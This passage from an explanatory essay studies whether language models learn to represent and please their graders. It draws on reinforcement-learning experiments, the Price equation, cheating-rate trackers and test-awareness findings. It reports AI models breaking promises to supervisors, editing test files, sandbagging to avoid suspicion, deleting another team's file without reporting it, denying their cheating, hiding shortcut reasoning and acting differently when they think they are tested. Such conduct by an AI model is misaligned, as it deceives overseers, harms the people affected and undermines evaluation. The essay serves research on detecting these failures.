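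A separate experiment tested honesty instead of the use of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but could then finish the task only by using it. When the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time, close to its rate before it had seen any documents. When they said the reverse, it broke its promise 9% of the time. The early checkpoint's rates were 40% and 24%. On the log-odds scale, the gap between the two conditions grew from about 0.7 at the early checkpoint to 4.2 at the late one. A test in which the model could falsify regulatory reports showed the same pattern.

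In a transcript the researchers chose as an example, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership objected to lying. It reasoned that an honest refusal would fail the grader's tests, wrote, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor," and then broke the promise. In the wise fool objection, Thorstad asks why a system that understands the case against a harmful act would still commit it. This transcript is a small example of a system doing so.

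### What the experiment rules out

The two copies of the late checkpoint received the same tasks and differed only in what they had read about the grader and the leadership. A routine triggered by the task alone would have made them behave alike, so it cannot explain the gap between 87% and 9%. The checkpoint used information about what the grader rewards, and information that a system uses is a representation in the strict sense. The checkpoint may also have many routines.

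Training a model to cheat seems to strengthen this representation. Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, had used reinforcement learning to produce two models that passed coding tests by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues gave both models the documents about coding style, which never mentioned editing tests. On short Python problems, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, shifted towards the grader's preferred way of building lists by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, the shift was 15 points compared with 2. A narrow habit of editing test files would not explain why the cheating versions shifted more towards the grader's preference.

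None of this shows that the models represent the grader as someone with wishes. The grader in the documents is an automated program, and a model could store "single quotes score higher" as it stores the boiling point of water. Evidence of a social concept of an evaluator would have to come from behaviour that a high score alone doesn't explain. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's testing of Claude Mythos in which the model got unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A system that represented only the scoring process would have taken the perfect score. The model instead gave up points, apparently to avoid suspicion, though one transcript can't establish how often this happens, and the reason a model writes down may not be what caused its behaviour.

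According to Højmark and colleagues' summary, Anthropic also monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's probes could distinguish environments where cheating was easy from those where it was not, and the difference grew during training. Steering against the representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. Some of that reward therefore probably depended on the representation, although steering can also lower reward just by disturbing the network.

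The main weakness of the o3 result is that it comes from one training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3 and did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret, because they had needed many attempts to find documents and training settings that worked. The effect may also appear only after more reinforcement learning than Olmo received, or with a different mixture of tasks.

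The experiment doesn't show why a model would want to please its grader. It might value a high score for its own sake, or it might want to avoid modification so that it can pursue something else later, as in deceptive alignment. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that people who find reward-seeking plausible should take several related motivations just as seriously, and that these pose different risks. Many of these motivations would produce the same behaviour while a grader is present.

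### Why varied training can favour a general strategy

Developers train their models on many kinds of task, partly so that the models learn general skills, but pleasing the grader is also a general skill. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, present a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training will favour strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

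The basic idea resembles natural selection, and the Price equation from evolutionary biology expresses it compactly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies that equation to language models. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's frequency after one training update is

Δ*T* = Cov(*w*, *s*) / *w̄*

Here *T* is the share of the model's answers that show the trait, and *s* is 1 for an answer that shows it and 0 for any other. The update multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor *w*, whose average is *w̄*, and then rescales the probabilities so they add up to one. The covariance is positive if *w* is higher on average for answers with the trait than for the rest.

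Suppose that a model reasons about its grader in 10% of its answers, and that an update multiplies the probability of each of those answers by 1.5 and leaves the others unchanged. The average factor is 1.05 and the covariance is 0.15 − 1.05 × 0.10 = 0.045, so the share of answers that reason about the grader rises by 0.045/1.05, or about 4.3 percentage points. If no answer had shown the trait, the covariance would have been zero and training could not have made the trait more common. The equation applies whatever the reason the trait is correlated with reward. If careful answers earn more reward and also happen to be the ones that mention the grader, such mentions will become more common even if they contribute nothing to the reward.

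Variety among environments matters because practice with a general strategy in one environment carries over to others. In an illustration with invented numbers, each environment has its own routine that earns full marks only there, while one general strategy, working out what the grader will reward, earns full marks everywhere. The model starts out strongly inclined to use routines, so each routine has a weight of 100 and the general strategy has a weight of 1. Each round of practice in an environment doubles the weights of that environment's routine and the general strategy. The model gets eight rounds in total.

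| Number of environments | Rounds in each | Weight of each routine | Weight of general strategy | Use of general strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 25,600 | 256 | 1% |
| 2 | 4 | 1,600 | 256 | 14% |
| 4 | 2 | 400 | 256 | 39% |
| 8 | 1 | 200 | 256 | 56% |

In every row the general strategy gets all eight rounds of practice, but each routine gets fewer as the number of environments grows. An earlier toy model, in *Physics of RL*, leads to a similar hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking can start out rarer and still dominate by the end if training is varied enough.

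The illustration generously assumes that the general strategy carries over perfectly between environments, and that training strengthens a strategy however seldom the model uses it. A real model learns little about a strategy it hardly ever tries. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes the resulting pattern as "rich-get-richer". The model's starting point therefore matters, and a model that has read a great deal about how graders work may begin with a larger weight on pleasing them.

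Another difficulty, raised by a reader of *Physics of RL*, is that arithmetic also generalises well across environments, and nobody would call it reward-seeking. Varied training also favours honest competence. It favours cheating only where the grader has faults and finding them is easier than doing the work.

The mathematics also applies whether or not the general strategy involves a social concept. If every grader in a training run is a script, a model might need to represent only how scripts compute scores. If the graders include scripts, other models and people, the model could use a single idea of what a grader would accept for all of them. Training with varied graders might therefore lead a model to form something like a concept of a grader, though no experiment seems to have tested this.

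### What cheating rates can and cannot reveal

Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan runs agents through ordinary tasks and measures the share of runs in which they cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of 20 models, at 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%.

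One of the scenarios shows why we can infer little about mechanism from such a figure. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The agent might have represented only file sizes, or it might equally have known that the team would object and kept quiet for that reason. Either way, the other team loses its file and the tracker records one instance of cheating.

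Cheating rates also depend heavily on the instructions. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three versions of the prompt. With no warning, the models cheated in 33.0% of attempts. With a list of forbidden behaviours and a threat of automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5%, although four models cheated more. The models that still cheated searched the web less and probed the testing system more. They may have been looking for a way round the rule, or the warning may have suppressed one routine and left another in place.

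Models' statements about their own cheating are not much help either. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in 2026, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of them would not admit to cheating when asked. Models' written reasoning can also mislead. In October 2026, Google reported that after a training run accidentally penalised a model for discussing shortcuts in its reasoning, the model discussed them less but more often took them without saying so. A model can cheat without putting the idea into words, so its silence is poor evidence that it either lacks the idea or is hiding it.

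To tell the three explanations apart, Gray Swan could rerun each scenario with a different scoring rule, and then again changing only what a reviewer had seen.

### Recognising a test

The idea of being tested may be the social concept with the clearest effect on today's agents. In late 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic found that new Claude models often considered whether they were in a test. Anthropic said this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

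Charles Ofria's digital organisms also behaved differently during tests, but they only had to match a few fixed inputs. Language models can draw on whatever they have read about how people test AI, and some go on to infer what the tester hopes to see. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preferences in a prompt, one model called the stated preference a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership instead. Another wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward it for doing so. Both models treated the scenario as someone's attempt to learn about them, and chose accordingly. The transcripts are selected examples, so they show that the inference can change a model's choice but not how often it does.

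An agent's beliefs about whether it is being tested can greatly affect its measured rate of cheating. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent cheats in 1% of runs when it thinks it is being tested and in 20% when it does not, and that it judges correctly 90% of the time both in tests and in real use. Testers will measure a cheating rate of 2.9%, while customers will see 18.1%. An agent with a fixed routine and no concept of being tested would cheat at about the same rate in both settings if the tasks were alike, so its cheating would be easy to find.

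Developers can try to close this gap by making tests more realistic, or by changing what a model believes without telling it, as the invented documents did. Højmark and colleagues are not sure how long the second method will keep working. A more capable model might notice that a belief was planted and hide the behaviour it was meant to bring out.
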